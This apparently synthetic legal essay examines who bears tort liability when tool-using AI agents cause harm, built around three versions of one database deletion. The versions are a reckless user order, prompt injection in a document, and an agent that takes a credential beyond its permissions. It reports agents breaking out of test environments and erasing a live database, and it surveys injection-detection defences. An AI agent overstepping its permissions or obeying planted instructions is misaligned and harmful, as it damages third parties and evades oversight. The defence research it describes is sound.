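# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm: User, Injected Content or Model

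## How a tool-using agent comes to do harm, and what a tort claim must prove

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, an e-mail account, a web browser or a payment service, and takes many steps on its own to finish a task. It can therefore delete a folder, send a message or spend money, while a chatbot can only describe doing so. When such an act injures somebody who had no part in the task, that person will usually turn to tort law, the branch of civil law under which people recover money from those who wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, judges have made most tort law, and it varies from state to state.

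Courts have only begun to apply tort law to agents. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In a smaller case, described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's spot.

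### From a request to an action

For example, a property manager might ask an agent to clear out old tenant files. A software company has built the agent into its property-management program, using a model that an AI developer trained. The manager is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The software company is the deployer, which puts the agent into service and sets its permissions and standing instructions.

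The run begins with those standing instructions, about a page of text describing the agent's job, its tools and what it must not do, followed by the manager's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format, such as one to list the files on the shared drive. An ordinary program, not the model, carries out the command with whatever permissions the deployer has granted and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then processes the whole text again and produces the next call. It might open a lease to see when the tenancy ended, delete that tenant's folder, and go on to the next tenant. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

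In symbols, let *c*ₜ be all the text the model has received by step *t*. Then

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *c*ₜ)  and  *c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ

where *a*ₜ is the action, *o*ₜ is the tool's result, and "+" means "followed by". The starting text *c*₁ is the standing instructions followed by the request. The letter π stands for the model's policy: its learned disposition to choose one action rather than another, given everything in its context. The "~" means that the action comes from a set of probabilities, so that identical text can lead to different actions on different runs. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list this instability among the ways in which such agents fall short of human ones.

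In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes the same process as a timeline for lawyers. The user gives an instruction at time *t*₀, the agent breaks it into subgoals at *t*₁, and from *t*₂ onward it picks tools, evaluates results and sometimes revises the subgoals. At any of these points the agent can depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both. Yao proposes that courts look for where this happened in the interaction log, the time-stamped record of prompts, tool calls, results and approvals.

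That search is harder than it sounds because everything in *c*ₜ reaches the model as a single stream of text. Markers label which parts came from the deployer, the user or a tool, but the markers are text too, and how much weight they carry depends on the model's training. There is no separate channel for commands, as there is in a well-built database program, so a sentence inside a file can affect the model as an order would. Such text is injected content, and placing it on purpose is prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) points out that injected text can look just like a legitimate instruction. It cites EchoLeak, a flaw that came to light in mid-2025, in which a doctored e-mail could cause Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An agent can also be redirected without an attacker. The paper notes that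 an ambiguous request or the slow drift of a long conversation can override a standing instruction. An old memo reading "everything in here can go" might do the same.

### One deletion, three versions

Suppose the clear-out goes wrong. The agent deletes a database belonging to another customer of the same storage service, a bookkeeping firm, which pays $100,000 to have it restored. The following versions of the case differ only in why the agent deleted the database.

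In version 1, the manager told the agent to delete everything on the shared drive without checking. The database was on the drive, and the agent deleted it with the rest.

In version 2, the manager asked the agent to delete only old tenant files. An outsider had sent in one of the documents on the drive, and it contained an instruction for the agent to delete the database. The agent opened the document to check its date, then deleted the database.

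In version 3, the manager again asked the agent only to remove old tenant files, and no document mentioned the database. The agent did not have permission to delete the database. When the missing permission blocked the agent during the removal, it found a credential in an unrelated file and used it.

Version 3 resembles a real incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Searching elsewhere, the agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to erase the storage volume holding the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually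 recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS lost its own database, whereas the bookkeepers in version 3 have no relationship with the agent, the manager or anyone who built the system.

### Sources and persons

In the formula for the loop, the source of a harmful action can be an instruction from the user or the deployer, injected content inside a tool result, or the policy. Strictly, every action depends on all the text and the policy together. In version 2, for example, a differently trained model might have ignored the planted line. Calling one of these three the source means that it made the difference, which engineers can check with attribution tests that remove or change one part of the input and measure how the chosen action changes.

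However, a court can order only a human being or a company to pay. The table relates each source of harm to the people and companies that could be ordered to pay.

| Source of the deletion | Who supplied it | Who else may have let it take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The user, or the deployer through its standing instructions | A developer whose model carries out destructive orders without asking |
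| Injected content | The attacker who planted it | A deployer who granted broad permissions; a developer whose model follows orders found in documents; a tool provider who passed the text along |
| Policy | The developer, by training | A deployer or user who left a credential within reach, or left the agent unwatched |

The model appears only in the left-hand column. If a jury thought the model was 40 percent to blame in version 3, the developer, the deployer or the user would have to bear that share, or it would fall on the bookkeepers. Officials and legislators have so far been unwilling to assign any of it to the model. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Yao describes a California statute, AB 316, that bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence by itself.

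The word "agent" can mislead here because in law it means someone who agrees to act for a principal. The principal may be liable for the agent's wrongs, as an employer may be for an employee's. Gabison and Xian argue that a language model cannot enter such a relationship because it cannot agree to it. They add that a principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent.

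Some scholars would hold developers and users liable for whatever would count as a tort if the model were a person. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this judges the wrong party's conduct. He imagines a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, gets a false "yes" and is poisoned. If the model made the answer up, one might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer had attached, the model behaved sensibly, but the developer may have been just as careless. He argues that it would be absurd for the developer to escape liability because the model behaved sensibly. The question should be whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a model that might behave this way. That seems right, and it holds for deployers and users as well. Each answers for what they did or failed to do about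 the model's behaviour.

### What the bookkeepers must prove

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damage. The plaintiff must prove all five against each defendant separately.

The usual guide to these elements is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a systematic statement of the common law by a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts often follow it but need not. Its volume on physical and emotional harm (American Law Institute, 2010) covers accidental personal injury and property damage.

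Duty is seldom the obstacle in a claim for property damage. For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010) explains that under this Restatement everyone owes others reasonable care, and a court may narrow that duty only in exceptional cases and for a stated reason of principle or policy. Steenson (2023) adds that the Restatement moves foreseeability from duty to breach, where it is one factor.

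Breach means falling short of reasonable care. A common test for it is the Learned Hand test. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) gives a version in which a defendant is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm, or *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of prevention, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose one unattended clear-out in 2,000 destroys a stranger's $100,000 database. The expected harm is $50 a run, so a confirmation screen that takes a dollar's worth of the manager's time is well worth adding. In a real case the parties would dispute *P*, and the developer and deployer would hold most of the data on it.

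To prove factual cause, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (the "but-for" test). More than one person's conduct can meet this test. In version 1, the deletion would not have happened if the manager had not given the order, or if the deployer had confined the agent to the tenant folders.

Scope of liability, traditionally called proximate cause, then limits a defendant's responsibility to harms arising from what the Restatement calls "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Deleting without checking risks losing records that somebody needs, so that loss is within the scope of liability, but a technician's broken ankle on the way to repair the server is not. Courts also decide as part of this element whether a later act, such as the attacker's in version 2, is a superseding cause that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.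 The damage in all three versions is the $100,000.

The bookkeepers might also bring a product liability claim against the developer, and perhaps the deployer. Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own intended design, and the maker is liable for that however careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, and a warning defect if its instructions or warnings are inadequate. Gabison and Xian note that anyone harmed by the product can sue anyone in the supply chain, which makes these rules attractive to a stranger with no contract. But the strictest rule, the one for manufacturing defects, may do little to help the bookkeepers. Herbosch observes that harmful outputs mostly stem from training, so lawyers usually class them as design defects, and the test for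 those weighs risks against benefits much as negligence does. In version 3 the bookkeepers would have to point to a reasonable alternative, perhaps a model trained to stop at a permission barrier. They would also first have to show that software is a product rather than a service, which Ramakrishnan finds no state court has clearly settled. In the European Union, according to Axios, a new product-liability directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

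### When the loss is only money

Many agent mishaps lose someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property, as when an agent pays a false invoice, books the wrong flights or accepts a terrible price. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the economic loss rule limits tort claims for it. People injured by an exploding toaster, for example, can sue the seller in tort, but the buyer of a toaster that merely won't toast has only a contract claim. Farnsworth (2016), who led the drafting of the volume on economic harm in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, explains the rule in *The Economic Loss Rule*.

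Courts state the economic loss rule in a broad and a narrow form. Some generally bar recovery in negligence for pure economic loss, with exceptions such as claims by clients against their lawyers or accountants. Farnsworth thinks the exceptions have made this version untenable. The Restatement keeps a narrower rule, which bars tort liability for pure economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing a contract between the parties. Outside that rule, a duty to protect other people's finances still needs a specific justification, but courts should approach new kinds of cases without a presumption for or against a duty.

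Farnsworth gives two main reasons why tort law limits claims for purely financial loss. First, people who have a contract, or could easily have made one, can divide financial risks better than a jury can. Second, financial losses spread, and liability for all of them would have no natural end. If a trucker destroys a bridge, for example, every restaurant on the far side loses customers, but the restaurants recover nothing from the trucker.

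The contract rule can matter a great deal when software fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for about $500 million. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge applied the economic loss rule, reasoning that two sophisticated businesses could have contracted out of it. Claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived. So did a narrowed fraud claim, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). PocketOS would probably face the same obstacle if it sued a supplier it had a contract with.

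Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that defrauds an innocent stranger to keep its user's online shop profitable. Even if the developer was careless in releasing the agent, orthodox doctrine gives the victim no negligence claim against the developer, because the developer had no duty to protect a stranger's financial interests. He compares this to a stock trader whose escaped parrot squawks market tips. Someone who buys on those tips has no claim against the trader. Current doctrine treats the two cases alike, but Ramakrishnan thinks they obviously differ and that courts should extend the duty of care to cover the fraud.

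The bookkeepers have no contract with the manager, the deployer or the developer, so the narrow rule does not apply to their claims against those parties. It might well defeat a claim against the storage service, because they do have a contract with it. American courts disagree on the harder question of whether deleting data damages property. If it does, the cost of restoration follows from property damage, and ordinary negligence law covers it. If it does not, a court that applies the broad rule could dismiss the case before considering who caused the loss. Neither of Farnsworth's reasons applies strongly here, since there was no contract to defer to and the loss is a fixed sum borne by one victim. The running case therefore treats the database as property. The bookkeepers' own clients, who may lose money while the records are down, are in the same position as the restaurants beyond the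 bridge.

### The question

The act that caused this single loss of $100,000 has three possible sources, and as many as five parties might have to pay: the user, attacker, deployer, developer and tool provider. Courts analyze human wrongdoing of this kind using factual cause, foreseeability, intervening cause (an act or event that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm) and comparative fault (the division of responsibility for one loss into percentages). Can courts use these concepts to distinguish the three versions from the evidence an agent's run leaves behind, and to handle a case where an instruction, a planted line and a badly trained policy all contribute to the same deletion? If so, who should pay in each version, and what should developers train a model to do when it receives a reckless order, opens a document with commands in it, or finds a credential that nobody gave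 it?

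## Factual cause: which input, or which model, made the difference

The bookkeepers must show that each defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the deletion. Section 26 of the Restatement uses the but-for test. Under the American Law Institute's commentary, the conduct need only be one cause among several, and the other causes may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. So a deployer who granted careless permissions cannot disprove factual cause just by blaming the attacker, and the same applies to an attacker who blames the model.

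The test compares what happened with what would have happened had the actor acted carefully, rather than not acted. In an earlier Restatement, the question is whether the harm would have occurred "had the actor not been negligent". For the manager in version 1, the comparison is with an order to delete old tenant files and check anything doubtful. For the deployer, it is with the same program confined to the tenant folders. For the developer, it is with the same agent running on a better-trained model, though it is far from obvious which model that should be.

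The but-for test is known to fail when either of two events would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose versions 1 and 2 happen together, so that the manager orders the agent to delete everything and a document on the drive also contains a planted instruction to delete the database. If either instruction were removed, the other would still have led to the deletion, so the test, read literally, makes neither a cause.

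A Minnesota court faced this problem in 1920 in *Anderson*, where a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the case has long stood for holding a wrongdoer liable even when another cause was also sufficient to produce the harm. Section 27 of the Restatement adopts that result by treating each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) reads the section as firmly supporting *Anderson* where both causes are wrongful, and the Restatement's commentary applies it even where the competing cause is innocent. The manager and the attacker could therefore both be liable for the double deletion.

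States do not all follow the Restatement here. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) adopted the but-for test for most cases and dropped an older "substantial factor" test as unnecessarily confusing. Where several sufficient causes operate at once, jurors there "do not have to make a but-for causation finding", according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Legal Newsline's *Plaintiffs lawyers take on causation too confusing, Massachusetts Supreme Court rules*. Texas still requires more than but-for cause. In a 2025 case, a pickup slid across an icy highway's median and collided with a truck. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant’s Negligence* (2025) explains that the state's supreme court required negligence to be a substantial factor, so that only a party "actually responsible for the ultimate harm" is liable. A Texas court could accept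 that the deployer's loose permissions were necessary for the deletion and still find them too minor to be a substantial factor.

### The same test, run by machine

Engineers have built software to defend agents against prompt injection by applying something very like the but-for test before harm happens. Before allowing a tool call, the software estimates whether the agent would have made that call without the outside text.

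*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside text caused a tool call by running the agent twice at every step. The second run uses the same request and past actions, but another model has rewritten the tool results to keep the facts and weaken any instructions. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports, so an order to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send it. If the second run proposes an equivalent call, the software carries it out; otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task. The past actions are kept fixed because a free second run would soon drift from the original for reasons unrelated to the outside text.

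The quantity they want to estimate is what they call the control effect of the outside text on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call given everything the agent has received, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability when the outside text can still supply information but can no longer direct the agent's actions. A large value means that the outside text caused the call. These probabilities are seldom available for commercial models, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the agent still makes the call in the second run.

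He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. None of the standard attacks succeeded in 882 cases. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.56 percent of them against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84 percent against Llama 3.3, while three rival defences on Gemini failed in 30 to 82 percent. The defence roughly doubles the text the model must process and triples the waiting time, from about 11 seconds to 32 on Gemini.

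In all the successful attacks, the planted text aimed to make the agent visit a website for further information, which the user's request might plausibly cover. The agent would do that without any pressure, so the call passed AttriGuard's test. A court that removed the wrongdoer's conduct from its comparison would remove the planted text altogether, whereas AttriGuard removes the text's force and leaves its information. An honest but mistaken memo that listed the database among a former tenant's files could therefore pass AttriGuard's test and still be a but-for cause of the deletion.

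Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do remove the text. Their software acts only when the agent proposes something with serious or irreversible effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. It takes out the user's request, then puts it back and takes out each tool result in turn, and measures how far the probability of the proposed action falls each time:

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

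*Y* is the proposed action, *C* is the whole context and *X* is the segment left out. A smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the probabilities. The software divides each score by the length of the action so that long commands do not get inflated scores. By default, it flags any outside segment that scores higher than the user's request. Another model then cleans the flagged segment, and the software hides the agent's earlier reasoning in case the planted instruction had influenced it. The agent then decides again.

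The defence reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to between 0 and 0.62 percent across three models and three styles of attack, but ordinary tasks took 1.22 to 1.30 times as long. On DoomArena, where the attacker is a model that adapts to the conversation, the share fell from 88.87 to 3.65 percent. The defence also made agents somewhat less useful. Gemini 3 Pro completed 86.6 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the defence and 92.8 percent without it.

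Comparing segments goes beyond testing for but-for cause, because the request may be just as necessary as the text that outweighs it. The comparison is closer to the Texas rule, under which a court weighs one cause against the others.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, remove nothing. They read the model's attention, which is a set of internal weights governing how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. They average the weights, giving most influence to layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, and train a small detector to find the exact stretch of text that acted as an instruction. The software then looks up who supplied that text and flags the call as unauthorised if

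authority(source of the instruction) < authority required for the action

The operator sets both levels. The researchers tested this method on two benchmarks: MCPTox, which hides commands in tool descriptions, and InjecAgent, which hides them in tool results. On average it caught 93.4 percent of the unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of the rest. It doesn't require running the agent again, though Gao and colleagues give no timings. But it needs access to the model's internals, so the bookkeepers could not apply it to a commercial model without the developer's help. It is also weaker proof of but-for cause than a re-run, because it examines patterns of attention and doesn't test what the agent would have done without the input. Its strength is separating what guided the agent from whether that source had any right to guide it, much as a court separates cause from breach.

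Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, use attention only to pick out the few most influential passages. A monitor model then applies written rules to those passages, one of which exempts instructions that the user's task requires. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 22 percent to 1 percent or less, and each check took 8.2 seconds. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, instead use a separate planner that sees only the request and the available tools, with no outside text. The planner lists the calls the task should need, and the software blocks any call to a tool not on the list. Attack success on InjecAgent fell from 72.8 percent to zero, with 1.49 percent false alarms, though the starting figure is high partly because they had told the test agent to obey commands in tool results. In version 2, the delete tool would be on the planner's list because the manager did ask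 for deletions. The result would depend on a second check, in which a model judges whether this particular deletion fits the request.

None of these defences would raise an alarm in version 1, where the manager's own order caused the deletion. They detect who steered the agent, and even a reckless user is entitled to steer it. Finding a hostile sentence somewhere on the drive would not clear the manager either. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing actions in long runs, includes a run in which a tool result contained an injected instruction but the agent just finished the user's task. The annotation labels the original request as the primary cause and the injection as a distraction.

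### Two causes of one deletion

Version 2 shows what these tests can and cannot give a court. The following probabilities are invented.

| What the agent receives | Probability that it deletes the database |
| --- | --- |
| The request and the planted line | 0.80 |
| The request alone | 0.02 |
| The planted line alone | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 |

Leaving out the planted line lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.02, an effect of 0.78. Leaving out the request lowers it from 0.80 to 0.10, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.48, far more than the 0.80 they are supposed to explain. Most of that 0.80 arises only when both inputs are present, so leaving out one at a time counts it twice.

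The double counting is not a problem for factual cause, because in law one event can have several necessary causes. The court has to decide whether the deletion would more likely than not have been avoided without the input in question. Out of 100 runs with both inputs, 80 end in deletion. At most 2 of those 80 would have done so without the planted line, so the line made the difference in at least 78, or 97.5 percent. By the same reasoning, the request made the difference in at least 70 of the 80, or 87.5 percent. Both are therefore factual causes. But an innocent factual cause creates no liability, and the manager was not careless in asking for old tenant files to be deleted.

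Courts already reason this way about toxic substances, using studies that compare the rate of a disease in people exposed to a chemical with the rate in people who were not. According to the American Law Institute, if exposure more than doubles the rate, courts have generally let a jury decide whether the chemical caused a particular plaintiff's illness. The planted line multiplies the rate of deletion by 40. An engineer can also do a better experiment on an agent than researchers can on patients, by running the same agent on the same text with and without the line.

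The usual way to get shares that add up to the total is the Shapley value, from game theory. It averages what each input adds across every order in which the inputs could arrive. The planted line raises the probability from 0 to 0.10 if it comes first and from 0.02 to 0.80 if it comes second, so its share is the average of 0.10 and 0.78, or 0.44. The request adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is 0.36. The two shares add up to 0.80, the probability with both inputs present.

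In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested both methods on artificial runs whose true causes he had set. One run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. The one-step-at-a-time method overcounted, as it does in version 2.

The Shapley value also handles the case in which the reckless order and the planted line are both present and either alone is enough to cause the deletion. If the agent is certain to delete the database on receiving either one, leaving out one at a time gives each an effect of zero, which is the same mistake the but-for test makes. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, in line with section 27. However, these numbers measure influence on the agent, while the percentages a jury assigns to the parties depend on how badly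 each behaved.

### What the model contributed

In version 2, the two Shapley values add up to the full 0.80, leaving no share for the model. This is because all four rows of the table used the same model, and the method can only assign credit to things it varies. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was blameless. A developer could truthfully report that the planted line and the request explain the entire deletion, even if the model was badly trained.

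Measuring the policy's contribution requires replacing it with another model. Shah's software can do this by swapping in a different model from a chosen step onward and letting the run continue. Suppose a reference model, given the same request and the same planted line, deletes the database with probability 0.05. Relative to that model, the policy accounts for 0.75 of the 0.80 probability of deletion.

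The policy's measured effect depends on the reference model. Compared with a model that deletes with probability 0.60, the policy adds only 0.20 to the probability of deletion. Compared with one that deletes with probability 0.90, it lowers the probability by 0.10, so the developer's model looks like a safety improvement. The choice of reference model can decide the lawsuit. With the 0.05 model as the baseline, at least 75 of every 80 deletions would not have happened, which easily meets the more-likely-than-not standard. With the 0.60 model, the minimum is only 20 in 80.

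Models differ in which planted instructions they resist. In Kim and colleagues' tests without any defence, one standard set of planted instructions succeeded 32.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. With a different set, the figures were 7.1 and 19.0 percent. A comparison with Claude would therefore count against Gemini's developer in the first case and in its favour in the second. A general safety ranking cannot settle whether the model made the difference, so the comparison has to use the text from the actual run.

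Product liability law already has a baseline, the reasonable alternative design. The plaintiff proposes the alternative and must show that it was reasonable, given its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. That rules out a model that refuses to delete anything, which would never delete the wrong file but couldn't be used to clear out files. Natural candidates are a rival's model from the same period, or the same model with further training or with a defence such as CausalArmor around it. The developer's own next version is harder to use, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident to prove a defect, unless the developer disputes that they were feasible.

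The rule does not make the choice of alternative easy, since experts would disagree about what was feasible and how much usefulness the safer model gave up. But it focuses the dispute on the right questions, because the claim that "the model caused it" is incomplete without a specific alternative for comparison.

In version 3, the answer depends almost entirely on the comparison with the reference model. Nobody planted anything, but the agent could not have made the deletion without the credential in the file. A leave-one-out test might therefore point to a file nobody had tampered with. The file was still necessary, which could matter in a claim against whoever left the credential there. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats the origin of an action's details and the policy basis for taking it as separate questions, which need separate searches of the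 record. The credential came from the file, but to learn whether the decision to use it came from the model's training, the experts would have to give the same run to a reference model, one that a reasonable developer could have released, and see whether it stopped at the missing permission.

### When the run will not repeat

All these calculations assume that somebody can re-run the case, which is harder than it sounds. One re-run proves little because identical text can lead to different actions. If 8 of 10 re-runs end in deletion, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.49 to 0.94. If 80 of 100 do, it is 0.71 to 0.87. Shah reports such intervals with his estimates, but a court need not require them. The American Law Institute criticises a court that refused to let plaintiffs proceed without statistically significant studies, arguing that how much evidence is enough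 is a legal question.

Random variation can also make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try even though nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo, as in drug trials. It replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then repeats the original action and lets the agent continue five more times. The effect of the replacement is the difference between the two success rates. Shah found a related problem. Re-deciding an early step means that every later choice is also made again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect. He therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

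The model itself may no longer be available in the same form. Companies run most commercial models on their own servers, and they update and retire them. Even the same version can give different results. In tests by He and colleagues, results changed between runs despite settings meant to prevent this, and they suspected that providers were sending requests to different machines or versions. If the original model is gone, an expert could use a substitute, as Kim and colleagues do with Gemma. They found that substitutes with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly for catching attacks. In court, though, a defendant could fairly object that the test shows what Gemma would have done, not what the original model did.

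Long runs also make these methods less reliable. Gao and colleagues' method caught 97 percent of unauthorised calls when the context was at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but 86 percent when it exceeded 2,048. A real agent's context can be many times longer. On travel tasks that needed up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard cut Llama's success at ordinary work by roughly a fifth, because small, harmless differences between the two runs kept triggering false alarms. Asking a language model to read the log and identify the step at fault takes less computation, but Shah reports that the best accuracy on a standard benchmark is only about 14 percent.

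Finally, the re-runs must take place in the same surroundings as the original run. *ReplayRCA* uses a simulated environment where software can repeat every recorded action and confirm that the results match byte for byte. Shah uses imitation tools. The manager's shared drive will have changed since the deletion, so an expert would need a backup from that day and a copy of the storage service where files can be deleted safely. These obstacles weaken the evidence, but 50 imperfect re-runs are still useful. The but-for test has always required jurors to imagine events they cannot observe, and without the re-runs they would have to guess.

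### Several agents and missing logs

Suppose the deployer's agent passes the file search to a second company's agent, which passes the deletion to a third company's. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the first agent may choose the others while it works, so that no human picked the combination and the deployer may not even know which agents took part. If the agents' messages survive, identifying the agent that made the difference is a manageable technical problem. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which holds the conversation fixed up to one agent's message, tries alternative messages from that agent, and compares the results. But Srinivasan reports that exchanges between agents typically aren't logged, and she argues that without them a plaintiff would find it almost impossible to show which agent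 caused the harm.

Section 28 of the Restatement helps somewhat by letting a plaintiff who cannot reasonably prove which of several wrongdoers caused the harm shift the burden of proof to them. However, the plaintiff must sue everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk and prove that at least one of them caused the harm. The bookkeepers would have to prove that each of the three companies was careless, and they could not sue a company whose involvement nobody had recorded.

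Proving factual cause therefore depends on the interaction log. The deployer is best placed to keep it, since its program carries out the tool calls and receives the results. The developer has its own record of what reached the model, and only the developer can preserve the model version. The storage service can show which credential was used to delete the database and when. The manager may have only what appears in the chat window.

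American tort law imposes no general duty to create such a log. Srinivasan proposes logging every hand-off between agents, including which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. The EU's AI Act, however, requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, although a program that tidies a landlord's files probably falls outside that category.

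In American federal courts, the duty to preserve existing logs begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which for the deployer might be the day the bookkeepers complain. If the deployer then lets the log expire and nothing can replace it, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to order measures that make up for the damage to the bookkeepers' case. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavourable, or enter judgment against the deployer, only if the deployer meant to deprive the bookkeepers of the evidence. Some state courts also let jurors infer that the log was unfavourable when it was lost through carelessness.

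The EU's new product liability directive is stricter with defendants. If a court orders a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The bookkeepers could not use this rule even in Europe, because the directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used for professional purposes.

These rules favor deployers that keep no records. A deployer that keeps a full log and destroys it after a complaint risks losing the case, but one that never kept a log has destroyed nothing. Unless a court treats the failure to keep records as careless in itself, the deployers that do keep them bear the loss for what they cannot prove.

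## Foreseeability and superseding cause: where the law ends responsibility

Factual cause rules out very few people. For example, the shop that sold the manager a computer is a factual cause of all three deletions, because none would have happened without the sale. Courts use scope of liability to narrow the group, and American law states that test in two ways.

Most courts ask about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this general kind. Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), a court asks instead whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks a toe. Handing over the loaded gun was careless because it might fire, and an unloaded gun would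 also have broken the toe.

Zipursky (2009) explains that the Restatement's drafters meant this harm-within-the-risk test to replace foreseeability in proximate cause. The two tests usually give the same result, since the risks that make conduct careless are ones a careful person would have foreseen. But harm within the risk is more useful in cases involving agents, because it requires the bookkeepers to say what a defendant did wrong before anyone argues about what was predictable.

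### Fireworks and furnace oil

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package from his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how the judges split. Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. The difference matters because a judge rules on duty and can dismiss a claim on that ground before trial.

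*The Wagon Mound* (1961) concerns an unexpected kind of damage, rather than an unexpected victim as in *Palsgraf*. A ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The crew could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. On appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire. An earlier English decision, *Polemis*, had imposed liability when a falling plank struck a spark in petrol vapour and burned a ship. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, the judge wrote that once an act is negligent, "the fact that its exact operation was not foreseen is immaterial". *The Wagon Mound* rejected that rule where the damage is of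 a different kind from what was foreseeable.

Five years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won their case with different evidence. That evidence led the trial judge to find that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. Test results may change the outcome for a developer in the same way, by showing what it should have known about a risk.

### Choosing the description

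Whether anyone could foresee an event depends on how one describes it. The deletion in version 3 has at least four accurate descriptions.

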